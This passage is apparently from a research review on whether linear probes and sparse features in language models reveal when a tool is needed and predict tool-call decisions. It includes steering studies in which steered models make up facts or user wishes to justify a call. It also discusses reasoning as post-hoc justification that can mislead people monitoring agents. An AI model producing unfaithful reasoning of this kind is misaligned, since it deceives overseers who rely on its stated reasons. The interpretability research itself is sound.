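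A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, showed the same pattern. Probes trained on all 80 layers at the last five tokens had an MCC of at least 0.4 at 86% of these positions on arithmetic and at 40% on TruthfulQA. Even on TruthfulQA, the probes that reached 0.4 did better than smaller models' yes-or-no answers when asked directly whether they needed a tool. Those answers had an MCC between −0.04 and 0.19, excluding one model that always answered no.

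Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that the difficulty of an arithmetic problem is visible in how it is written. Their problems range from 21 + 59 to 867 × 671 and strings of up to 39 single-digit terms. A model is more likely to make a mistake when the factors are bigger or the string is longer, and a probe can detect either feature even if the model has not assessed itself. The wording of a factual question reveals much less about its difficulty. Mistral 7B was right about when Charles Darwin was born but wrong about A. A. Milne's birth year, and the two questions differ only in the name.

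This is plausible, but the two datasets differ in other ways. The arithmetic probes had about 2,800 training examples and the TruthfulQA probes about 570, and the paper doesn't report results for arithmetic probes trained on as few. TruthfulQA is also unusual because it is built around common falsehoods, and a model that has learned one may have no internal sign that anything is wrong. The result on TriviaQA suggests that the need to look up ordinary facts is easier to read, although an AUROC and an MCC can't be compared directly. Finally, choosing the best of hundreds of probes using only 245 test questions will make the best positions look somewhat better than they are.

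When the labels are the same for every model, the scores can be close to perfect. *ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separated requests that need a tool from requests that don't with an AUROC above 0.998, using one middle layer in each of three small Qwen2.5 models. With shuffled labels the AUROC fell to 0.50, so the probe wasn't only memorising its training data. But the probe may succeed at this task just by recognising the kind of request, which isn't enough to predict which sums a particular model will get wrong.

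### Sparse features at each step of an agent's run

An agent makes many decisions in one task, and its need for a tool changes as results come in. Tatsat and Shater trained their Tool-Need Probe on recorded runs from NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling dataset. They cut each run just before a step and had GPT-OSS 20B or Gemma 3 27B read everything up to that point. The label is "yes" if the recorded run goes on to call a tool. The labels are therefore the same for both models and don't depend on whether either could have done without the tool.

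Their probe doesn't use the hidden state h directly. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Ferrando and colleagues used on familiar names, first turns it into a much longer list of features z and can then rebuild it:

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc, W_dec, b_enc and b_dec are learned, and φ sets most entries of z to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the dictionary. Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping only a few features active. For example, a hidden state of (3, 4) has two non-zero numbers, but if the dictionary contains the direction (0.6, 0.8), one feature with the value 5 can represent it. Researchers hope that individual features correspond to things a person can recognise.

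Tatsat and Shater applied existing public autoencoders to six layers of GPT-OSS and four of Gemma. They kept the features that best separated the two labels, 200 for GPT-OSS and 2,000 for Gemma, and fitted a logistic regression to them. For comparison, they trained probes on the hidden states themselves.

| Accuracy on new steps | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
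| Hidden states | 81.8% | 81.0% |

About half the steps need a tool, so guessing would score about 50%. The sparse-feature probes have an MCC of 0.51 for GPT-OSS and 0.43 for Gemma, calculated from the published counts of right and wrong predictions.

Using the autoencoder lowers accuracy by 6 to 10 points, but this may not be true of autoencoders in general. In another paper titled *To Call or Not to Call*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained their autoencoders partly on tool-use text, and about five features predicted almost as well as the whole hidden state. However, their probe had a different target, whether the model would call a tool or ask the user for missing information.

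In one recorded run, a conversation about company finances, the probe's predicted probability of needing a tool was 0.63 when the user asked for Johnson & Johnson's earnings schedule. It fell to 0.16 and then 0.04 over the next two steps on the same request, presumably because the data had arrived. The topic had not changed, so the probe must have been responding to something else. A later reading is harder to interpret: the probability was only 0.02 at a step about Emerson's income and cash flow, but the published trace doesn't give the correct label for that step.

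The researchers also let GPT-OSS make its own decisions in 760 new runs. It failed to call a tool at 34% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about 75% of these missed calls. In the main test, the probe flagged 74% of all steps that needed a tool and 23% of those that didn't. If it only detected upcoming calls, it should have flagged a much smaller share of the missed calls.

Tatsat and Shater accept the loss of accuracy because someone auditing an agent can inspect the features behind a warning. For GPT-OSS, 13 of the 20 most important features were in layer 23, the last one they monitored. Setting the top ten features to zero changed the probe's decision on 4 of 10 test steps. For Gemma, removing 200 features changed the decision on only one step. This experiment altered the probe's input, not the model, so it can't show whether the model uses those features to decide.

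The features are hard to connect with needing help. A language model wrote short descriptions of them from the text that activated them most. The top five for GPT-OSS are about mathematical expressions, numerical data, legal and formal language, sequences of numbers, and measurements. Gemma's include punctuation and common words. These describe the kind of text in the conversation, and none mentions missing information or the model's limits.

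## Whether the probes read need or only the topic and difficulty of the request

Someone who has never used Qwen3-8B could guess that it will get 20 + 20 right and 39006255142 × 342002902703 wrong. A probe could make the same guess from the length of the numbers. It would then have a high AUROC even if it used no information about how good Qwen3-8B is at multiplication. This is the main objection to the claim that models represent their need for tools.

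### The objection

The objection has three premises:

1. The text of a request predicts whether a model will fail. Long numbers, obscure names and certain subjects all make failure more likely.
2. Hidden states contain information about the text, including its topic and the size of its numbers.
3. Training pushes a probe towards any feature that predicts the label, whatever that feature is.

If all three are true, a probe can score well although the model makes no assessment of itself.

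Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, state the problem formally. They divide the information in a hidden state into a question side, which any model reading the question could have, and a model side, such as whether this model has learned the fact. Only the use of model-side information counts as self-awareness, and they estimate it by subtraction:

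score from the model side ≈ score from both sides − score from the question side alone

A probe can use several shortcuts that depend only on the question. Llama-3-8B's error rate on one set of factual questions varied so much by subject that a probe could do well just by identifying the subject. A guess at a two-option question is right half the time, so a probe can learn that the model is less likely to get such questions wrong. A probe can also learn which kinds of question have incomplete answer keys. For example, if the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, "mathematics" counts as an error.

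In one sense, a probe at the pre-generation position always depends on the text, because the hidden state there is fixed by the prompt and the model's weights. What matters is which information the probe uses. "The model represents the need for a tool" could mean that the hidden state contains:

- **Request information:** the topic, kind or general difficulty of the request.
- **Self-information:** this model's own chance of failing, beyond what another reader of the request could infer.
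- **A working signal:** something the model uses when it decides whether to call, which takes steering or patching to establish.

Labels based on each model's own failures do not settle the matter. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B different labels on at least 1,507 of the 4,000 arithmetic problems. But suppose that six requests get steadily harder and that two models fail from different points onwards:

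| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Model B | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The two models' labels differ on two of the six requests, yet a probe that measures only difficulty has an AUROC of 1 for both models. Training sets the threshold for each model separately.

### Tests that could answer it

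| Test | Expected result if the probe uses only request information |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the request's text alone | It does as well as the probe |
| Predict one model's failures from another model's hidden states | They work as well as the model's own |
| Test on kinds of task left out of training | The probe does badly, unless the new tasks share the same cues |
| Compare requests that look equally hard | The probe does no better than guessing |

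*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues that a probe is evidence of internal information only to the extent that it outperforms a classifier trained on features of the prompt, such as its length, subject and keywords. According to the paper, most probing studies omit this comparison. It also warns that if the test questions are either easy ones about the past, which the model gets right, or ones about events after its training, which it gets wrong, a probe can succeed by detecting "2025" in the text. The paper's remedy is to add obscure older questions that the model also gets wrong. The invented events in When2Tool's hard tasks create a similar problem.

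A probe may beat a small text classifier only because the large language model represents the request better than the classifier does, so the result doesn't show that the probe reads need. Comparing the probe with another language model of similar size is fairer.

### Sun and colleagues' tests

In each category, Sun and colleagues trained a probe on three of the five single-step environments and tested it on all five. When they used the probe to control tool calls, the trade-off between accuracy and number of calls was close to that of a probe trained on every environment. They conclude that the probe learned general signals, not shortcuts tied to one environment. However, three of the five test environments were also in the training data, and a shortcut can work across a whole category. For example, the fact-lookup and historical-year environments both use invented names in their hard tasks.

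They also applied their Qwen3-4B probe, trained on When2Tool, to ordinary factual questions without retraining it. The last column shows results for new probes trained on questions from each dataset.

| Dataset | AUROC of the When2Tool probe | AUROC of a retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA | 0.742 | 0.798 |
| Natural Questions | 0.731 | 0.746 |
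| MuSiQue | 0.695 | 0.640 |
| Bamboogle (63 questions) | 0.675 | 0.802 |

This is a harder test because the questions are about real people and events, so the probe can't have succeeded by spotting invented names or 12-digit numbers. It must use something broader, but that could still be information about the request, such as whether the question is about an obscure person or combines several facts, either of which makes it harder for almost any model. Sun and colleagues compare their probe with measures of the model's confidence, but not with a classifier given only the text. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' correctness direction beat such a classifier on some datasets, so hidden states can contain information that the classifier doesn't extract from the text.

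Successful transfer can also mislead. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that marking answers by rough rules can create a probe signal that survives transfer tests. Sun and colleagues use such a rule on these datasets, marking an answer correct if it contains the right string.

In a third experiment, Sun and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on the benchmark's difficulty levels would work as well as the original, which was trained on the model's own failures. They trained the second probe for Qwen3-4B to tell easy tasks from hard ones, and used each probe to decide when the model should call a tool. At a similar number of calls, the original probe gave slightly better results, with 84.8% accuracy at 0.456 calls per task against 82.2% at 0.469 for the difficulty probe. The original probe also did better at another pair of settings, with 88.5% accuracy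 at 0.582 calls per task against 85.5% at 0.644.

The original probe had an advantage because it trained on 900 tasks, including medium ones, while the difficulty probe trained on only 600. The levels are also coarse. Multiplications within one level can differ in length, and a probe trained on the model's failures can learn those differences without any self-information. The experiment supports the conclusion that the model's own failures are more useful training labels than "easy" and "hard", but Sun and colleagues say it does not show that their probe is independent of surface cues.

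### Predicting one model's failures from another's hidden states

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran the cross-model test with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes to predict whether a model answers a question correctly, which is the reverse of Sun and colleagues' label for tool need. To predict Qwen's mistakes, for example, they trained one probe on Qwen's hidden states at the end of the question and others on the hidden states of Llama, Gemma and a text-embedding model of similar size.

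Over all test questions, a model's own hidden states predicted its results little or no better than another model's hidden states did. On factual questions, the two worked about equally well for Llama and Qwen, and in mathematics they did so for all three models. But the models also succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so any information about Llama itself in Llama's hidden states would also help predict Qwen's results. To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues looked separately at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

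On those factual questions, each model's own hidden states predicted its results slightly better than any other model's did. In a rerun that added the larger Qwen3-32B, the advantage for the original three models was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC averaged over layers, and at most 0.081 at the best layer. The published figures imply that probes on the models' own hidden states reached only about 0.53 to 0.61 AUROC at the best layer. The advantage first appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and grew from there. Ashuach and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is retrieving facts from memory.

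In mathematics, a model's own hidden states had no advantage over those of other models, even where the models disagreed. On GSM1K, a set of school word problems, the other models' hidden states usually predicted better.

These results make it harder to tell why Cheng and colleagues' probes scored higher on arithmetic than on TruthfulQA. If arithmetic is like the mathematics here, probes can reach those higher scores without any information specific to the model. However, plain sums may behave differently from word problems. Running the cross-model test on Cheng and colleagues' sums would check this directly, since the models' labels differ on so many of them.

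### Keeping difficulty the same

One way to rule out difficulty is to compare a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same question. Before generation, the hidden state is identical for every attempt, so this comparison requires hidden states from after the model has begun writing.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared right and wrong attempts at the same question, before either had stated an answer, in models that pass the text through the same layers repeatedly. On 73 pairs of attempts at 43 questions, the probe separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.740 (95% interval 0.636 to 0.831). Token probabilities and features of the question picked the right attempt only 52% of the time, so the probe must have used something about the attempt itself.

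Comparing different questions gave a much less clear result. Hidden states added only about 0.05 to the AUROC of a baseline that included six features of the question, a gain that the paper's plan, fixed in advance, classes as unresolved. The gain also doesn't measure how much self-information the hidden states contain, because that information may overlap with the question's features. For example, a question about a little-known person is hard for most models, and this model is likely to fail it too. A subtraction like the one Seo and colleagues use credits all of that overlap to the question.

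Another way is to build tasks whose wording doesn't reveal the answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, the model reads about an ant moving around a grid and checks a proposed final position. The wrong positions are the true endpoints of other paths, so a classifier that saw only the proposed position scored 0.500, no better than guessing. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output scored 0.59. On paths too long for the model to follow silently, they scored 0.58 and 0.54. The probe therefore did well only on the short paths, which the model could partly follow.

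This experiment tests whether a probe can recognise a correct answer, but a similar design could test whether a probe can detect when the model needs a tool. Researchers could pair multiplications with equally long numbers, one that the model reliably gets right and one that it doesn't. A probe that still told them apart would have to be using more than the length of the numbers.

### Which kind of tool, and which tool

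In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify what sort of help a request calls for: whether it needs outside information, whether that information needs processing, and whether fulfilling the request changes something in the world, such as by making a booking. Many of the requests come in sets of eight about the same scenario, one for each combination of these properties, so a probe can't identify the properties from the topic alone.

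In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probes got all three properties right for 92.5% to 94.8% of test requests, compared with 86.0% for the best text-only classifier. Choo and colleagues also wrote requests with misleading wording. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a live inventory check, but the request already contains the number it asks for. The probes scored 58% to 62% on these requests, and the text classifiers scored 36% to 39%.

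The hidden states therefore contain more than keywords or topic, but the information is still about the request, because the labels are the same for every model. Even a perfect score would show only that the model has processed the request well enough to tell a lookup from a calculation.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied which tool a request needs. (They are not the Wu, Lee and colleagues who measured utility.) For each tool, they averaged the hidden states at the last prompt token over example requests. They then matched each new request to the tool whose average was closest in direction to the request's own hidden state. For comparison, they repeated this with text vectors from a small sentence encoder, which had access to neither the tool list nor the language model's hidden states.

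The table gives results on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Tuned models are base models, which are trained only to continue text, that have been trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Writes the correct tool (%) | Correct tool identified from hidden state (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, base | 2 | 69 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 3 | 75 |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 5 | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 10 | 82 |
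| Gemma 3 4B, tuned | 92 | 74 |
| Gemma 3 12B, tuned | 95 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 90 | 53 |

The sentence encoder identified the correct tool for 81% of requests, and only one of the seven models did better, by one percentage point. On a MetaTool task with ten similar tools, the encoder scored 75%, and the hidden states of three tuned models scored 43%, 72% and 77%. Wu and colleagues accept that the hidden state may identify the tool only because it reflects the topic of the request.

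In the base models, a tool can be readable from the hidden state even when the model isn't about to call it. Base models might only struggle with the format of a call, so Wu and colleagues wrote the opening of the JSON for them. This didn't fix Gemma's calls, although the base version of Qwen3-4B wrote calls well with or without the help. The averages from base Gemma 3 4B also worked on the tuned version, and those from the tuned version worked on the base, with 78% to 93% of their usual accuracy in the middle layers. Much of the readable information was therefore present before tuning, and tuning made the models much better at turning it into a call. The same could be true of information about whether a tool is needed.

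Topic isn't the whole explanation, however. In simulated airline customer service, where every tool concerns the same subject, a probe still predicted which tool the model would call next, and did so better than probes trained on shuffled labels or random noise. Those controls rule out memorisation, but the probe could still be relying on cues in the conversation, such as a customer asking to cancel. Wu and colleagues' steering experiments are better evidence that the model uses such a signal, but they concern the choice between tools rather than the need for one.

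### Probes for mistaken calls

Probes that predict whether a model's call is wrong might seem to avoid the objection that they read only the request's topic and difficulty, because such errors depend on the model. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 750 BFCL requests each and analysed the 14 that called tools most reliably. Their probes used the hidden state at the last token of the finished call, not of the prompt. Most had an AUROC above 0.80, and AUROC was about 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with about 8 billion.

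The programming language of the request alone could produce scores not far below these. Qwen3-8B got about 96% of Python calls right but only 60% of Java calls and 62% of JavaScript calls. A rule that flagged every Java and JavaScript request would catch 59 of the model's 84 errors and wrongly flag 91 of its 666 correct calls, for an AUROC of 0.78. Across all 14 models, the rule's AUROC ranges from 0.68 to 0.79. Yeats and colleagues do not report a text-only baseline.

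They do report that probes trained on some kinds of error, such as missing arguments, detected others, such as arguments of the wrong type, with an AUROC above 0.75 for many models. They see this as evidence of a general representation of correctness. But if both kinds of error are more common in Java and JavaScript, a probe that detected the programming language would transfer too.

Language can't explain every result. Llama-3.1-8B made too many errors for the main analysis, but in a separate comparison its probes reached 0.90 to 0.95, while the language rule reached only 0.48. Most of its errors were arguments of the wrong type, which are visible in the finished call. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* found that a classifier using ten features of a model's written answer usually matches or beats hidden-state probes, and the same may be true here. These probes could help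 catch bad calls, but they provide little evidence of whether the model's hidden states encoded a need for the tool before the call.

In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes on hidden states from ordinary runs, taken at the last prompt token before each step of an agent's task. They tested the probes on new tasks, both in ordinary runs and under three adversarial conditions. They compared the probes with simple uncertainty scores, including the average entropy of the call's tokens and self-consistency, which measures how often four sampled calls agree. The table gives AUROCs for detecting a wrong call, with ranges for the adversarial conditions.

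| Model | Runs | Probe | Token entropy | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | Adversarial | 0.62–0.71 | 0.71–0.73 | 0.65–0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Adversarial | 0.58–0.64 | 0.78–0.82 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Adversarial | 0.43–0.73 | 0.76 | 0.67–0.73 |

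Token entropy scored higher than the probe for every model in every condition, including ordinary runs, but most of the differences could be due to chance. Only 6 of 72 comparisons were significant after correction for multiple tests. All 6 favoured the uncertainty scores, and all came from the one condition where the probe for Qwen2.5-14B fell to 0.43.

The comparison puts the probes at a disadvantage, because entropy is computed from the call the model has written, while the probes use only what precedes it. The probes also had little training data, with 1,027 ordinary steps across all three models, and used only the last layer. Still, a signal that reflected the model's own reliability should degrade less than this when conditions change. The results are less informative about undercalling, because Bhandari and Lingthep had to exclude 311 steps where the model should have called a tool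 but didn't. Those steps have no call tokens from which to compute entropy.

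## Predicting the decision to call before the model reasons

Probes can also predict very well whether a model will call a tool, regardless of whether it needs one. But in some set-ups, the way a language model works almost guarantees a high score, so we can learn little from the result about how the model decides.

### When the prediction is trivial

With thinking off, the first output token often settles the matter, as it does in the prompts that Gong and colleagues built. Its scores come from the final layer's hidden state h at the last prompt token. If u_call and u_word are the rows of the scoring matrix for the opening tag and for the best competing word, the tag wins when

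(u_call − u_word)·h > 0

The difference between the call token's score and the word token's score is already an untrained linear probe, with w = u_call − u_word and b = 0. This probe is never wrong if the software always picks the top-scoring token. A probe trained on the same hidden state only has to approximate it. The trained probe's AUROC is high, but researchers could have gotten the same information by letting the model write one more token.

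In a study of which tool a model picks, Wu and colleagues found that steering the last layer at the last prompt token changed only the scores for the first output token. This steering could not switch a call from `get_weather` to `get_news`, because both names begin with the token "get" and the model completed the name from the unsteered prompt.

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to read a group conversation and write one symbol for whether an assistant should speak up or stay silent. A probe on the model's hidden states at the prompt predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a classifier that saw only the text. They describe the nearly perfect score as expected for a model that decides directly.

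Predictions from earlier layers are more informative. Cheng and colleagues predicted calls with an MCC of at least 0.4 from most layers and positions they tried, although the signal was clearest in late layers near the end of the prompt, where the trivial explanation applies. In Qwen3-4B, Ke and colleagues predicted whether the model would fail to make a call it should make, with an AUROC of 1.00 from layer 21 of 36 onwards. At layer 21, the model still had more than a dozen layers to run before it scored any token.

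A model that reasons at length before it acts is the other informative case. Its first output token is part of the reasoning whether or not a call follows, so the scores for that token don't determine whether the model will make a call.

### Probes before and during reasoning

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied this second case in two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They tested the models on When2Call, the benchmark where the right response depends on the tools supplied, and on a set built from BFCL. The BFCL set combines simple requests that an available tool can handle with requests that none can.

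The paper says that about 57% of the When2Call examples require a call and 12% a direct answer. But in the benchmark, which Ross and colleagues created, a direct answer is always wrong, so the percentages may describe what a model did. This discrepancy doesn't affect the probes, because their labels record whether the model itself called a tool.

The researchers let each model reason and act, then collected its hidden states at nine positions, from just before generation to the end of the reasoning, where the model acts. They trained a separate logistic regression for each position and sampled layer. Before the first reasoning token, the regression on the best layer predicted the eventual decision with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the AUROC dropped, but it was close to 1 again by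 the end. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same pattern.

The high score at the end is unsurprising because by then the model has usually written what it will do and is about to do it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) makes a related distinction between a signal for the final answer and a signal for whatever the model will write next.

The early and final probes agreed on more than 80% of requests for the two main models, and less often for GPT-OSS-20B. Where they disagreed, the model may have changed its decision while reasoning or the early probe may have been wrong, and the agreement rate doesn't show which.

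Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning causes the dip by introducing uncertainty as the model checks its first inclination. The probe's position could also explain it. The pre-generation position always holds the same piece of the prompt template, while the token 5% of the way into the reasoning could be any word. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes on single tokens within the reasoning predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B little better than chance, while probes that combined many tokens worked.

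Decisions to refuse a request follow a similar curve. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, compared the hidden states of four reasoning models in runs that ended in a refusal and runs that didn't. The two groups were well separated at the first reasoning token, less so through the middle, and well separated again at the end. But a decision can be nearly fixed even when it is hard to read from one token. When the researchers cut the reasoning off after 20% and sampled several responses from that point, the responses nearly always agreed on whether to refuse.

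### Steering the decision

To test whether the early signal affects the call, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the models with their call vector, which they computed from pre-generation hidden states. For each model, benchmark and direction, they used 100 requests that they had not used to compute the vector. The table shows results for the strongest steering with thinking on, which was α = 12, or 30 for GLM on BFCL, where the hidden states were much larger. The last two columns give the average reasoning length in tokens, without and with steering.

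| Model, benchmark and aim | Decisions flipped | Length where the decision flipped | Length where it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, remove calls | 49% | 537 → 741 | 208 → 477 |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, add calls | 62% | 420 → 735 | 158 → 156 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, remove calls | 26% | 442 → 791 | 266 → 474 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, add calls | 53% | 431 → 598 | 307 → 305 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call, remove calls | 11% | 1,062 → 1,606 | 678 → 645 |
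| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call, add calls | 21% | 542 → 568 | 261 → 365 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL, remove calls | 58% | 623 → 1,262 | 259 → 565 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL, add calls | 79% | 716 → 959 | 709 → 819 |

(The paper's count of reasoning lengths implies 45% for the first row, not 49%.) The unrelated true-or-false vector flipped no decisions in any setting, which is good evidence that the call direction has a specific effect.

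But the experiment doesn't show when the model decides. The vector comes from the state before reasoning, yet the researchers added it both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote its reasoning. The decision could therefore have flipped at any point in that process. Adding the vector only at the pre-generation position, and not during the reasoning, would be a more direct test.

Turning thinking off made Qwen3-4B harder to steer. On When2Call, the strongest steering removed 18% of calls and added calls to 29% of requests with thinking off, compared with 49% and 62% with thinking on. This difference would be surprising if the model had already decided before reasoning. With thinking on, the steering vector acts on hundreds more tokens, and the text written under steering influences what the model writes next, so some of the effect probably passes through the reasoning itself.

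Steering lengthened the reasoning in 13 of the 16 groups in the table, including all those where the decision flipped. Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret this as the model trying to resist or rationalize the steering. Strong steering might also lengthen the reasoning by disrupting it. The paper doesn't report reasoning lengths for steering with the unrelated vector, and those lengths could rule this out.

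In all eight rows, the model reasoned longer without steering on the requests whose decisions steering flipped than on the others, though the difference in the last row is tiny. Steering seems to work best where the decision was less clear to begin with.

### Reasoning that justifies an added call

In one example, the user writes "play baby Shark" and the only available function, `set_volume`, adjusts the volume. Before Qwen3-4B starts to reason, the probe gives a 0.16 probability of a call. Without steering, the model reasons that no function plays music and tells the user so. When steered towards calling, it notes that the function only changes the volume, but assumes the user must want it anyway and calls it with the volume set to 100.

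Steering in the other direction added unfounded doubts to the model's reasoning. Asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the unsteered model called a search function after five sentences of reasoning. The steered model wrote almost three times as much, including doubts about whether the city name needed a state, and asked the user for more details. In a third case, a request for the weather in Quintana Roo, steering made the reasoning 3.57 times as long, but the model still made the same call.

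GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted the steered responses into six categories. They agreed on 161 responses in which steering had added a call. In 156 of these, the steered model either made up facts or user wishes to justify the call, or mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it for weak reasons. When steering removed a call, the most common change was longer hedging for Qwen3-4B on When2Call and visible wavering for GLM on BFCL.

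Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that reasoning often justifies a decision the model has already made. If so, people who monitor an agent by reading its reasoning may learn little about why it acted.

The figure of 156 out of 161 is weaker evidence than it looks. When the model originally declined to call, there was often no suitable tool or a required detail was missing. To justify a call for such a request, a model has to invent or ignore something, whether it reasons before or after deciding. The examples also come from models that were artificially pushed toward calling, so they show that reasoning can justify a call, but not how often it does so in normal use.

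Probes can also predict a model's answer to a question before it reasons. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. On three of them, probes applied before the reasoning predicted the final answer with an AUROC of 0.81 to 1.00. On the fourth, logical deduction, where reasoning generally helped most, the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When steering forced a wrong answer, the models sometimes made up a premise to support it, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

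### What the request gives away

A probe may also be predicting the call decision from the request alone. Someone who reads "play baby Shark" and sees that the only available tool is a volume control can predict that a sensible model won't call it, even if the model makes its decision entirely while reasoning. An AUROC above 0.90 before reasoning may therefore mean only that most of the requests are easy.

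In both benchmarks, the prompt itself likely helps predict whether the model will call a tool. Some When2Call prompts come with no tools, and others lack a detail that the tool requires. The BFCL set mixes two collections, one where the tools fit the request and one where they don't, and the collections may also differ in style. A classifier given the prompt's text could use these differences to predict calls. Esakkiraja and colleagues don't test such a classifier, so it's unclear how much of the AUROC comes from a decision inside the model and how much from the request.

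Ri and colleagues report a text baseline for refusals that scores close to chance for most models, while their probes score 0.84 to 0.95. However, the baseline uses only the first word of the reasoning, not the user's request, so it can't rule out that the outcome is predictable from the request alone. They acknowledge that some prompts are clear enough to make early prediction easy.

Mendi and Bent had the original Qwen3-8B, with thinking on, decide whether to speak up in the same group conversations. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the model's decision with an AUROC of 0.664, barely above the 0.631 of a classifier trained on the text. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976. In this task, the model seems to form its decision largely while it reasons.

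This is the strongest evidence against applying "decide first, think afterwards" to reasoning models in general, but it may not apply to tool calls. Developers train models heavily on when to call tools, and probably very little on when to interrupt a conversation. Qwen3-8B was also bad at the task. With thinking off, it chose to speak at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent.

Repeated runs of the same prompt can also show how much of the decision is settled before generation. The hidden state at that point is the same on every run, so if a model calls a tool on seven of ten runs, the state can determine the probability of a call but not the outcome of each run. Ke and colleagues ran each prompt eight times with thinking off. Qwen3-4B called a tool on some runs but not others for 143 of the 1,184 prompts that offered no suitable tool, or about 12%. They removed these prompts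 before training and testing their probes, which makes the remaining decisions easier to predict.

### Tendencies that reasoning changes

A model's early tendency to call a tool can change once it reasons. Ke and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's rate of overcalling was 29.7% with thinking off and 0.7% with thinking on, while its rate of missed calls rose only from 17.3% to 19.1%. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B made calls in 84% of episodes about molecules with thinking off and 12% with thinking on, although a 2,048-token limit on thinking may have affected the 12% figure.

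Switching thinking on also changes the prompt, which may weaken the model's tendency to call before it starts reasoning. A difference between the two modes therefore doesn't prove that reasoning changed the decision. Comparing predictions before and after the reasoning, within thinking mode, is a more direct test. In four Qwen3 models, Ke and colleagues predicted missed calls with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98 before the reasoning and 0.99 to 1.00 after it, so missed calls were mostly predictable before the model reasoned.

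For overcalls, the AUROC rose from 0.61 before the reasoning to 0.79 after it in Qwen3-4B, but fell from 0.93 to 0.74 in Qwen3-8B. Ke and colleagues conclude that the model forms the decision to overcall during reasoning, based on average precision, which rose for all four models. Neither measure is likely to be reliable, because so few overcalls are left in thinking mode.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tracked how GPT-OSS-20B chose its moves through a small maze by interrupting its reasoning at many points and forcing it to choose one of four directions. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the direction it eventually took had an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 of a random choice. The most probable direction changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

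The choice had thus settled by halfway through the reasoning, though the model usually didn't state it until hundreds of tokens later. The first half of the reasoning did affect the choice. When the researchers gave the model reasoning from a different decision and forced it to choose, its choice followed that reasoning, while changing its hidden states had only limited effects.

How early a model settles on a choice probably depends on how hard the choice is. On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall, Boppana and colleagues could predict the models' answers almost as soon as reasoning began. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, their predictions started near chance and improved as the models reasoned. Tool decisions may differ in the same way. Choosing not to call `set_volume` for a song is like answering a recall question, and early probes should predict it well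 whether or not the model has already committed to a decision. Reasoning is more likely to affect the decisions that Esakkiraja and colleagues flipped, since the models reasoned longest on those requests even without steering.

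## How the network produces the call

A probe can predict a tool call without showing how the network produces it. Gong and colleagues studied how Qwen3-8B produces a call with thinking off by tracing the effect of a single verb in the user's request through the layers to the tag that opens the call.

### One changed verb

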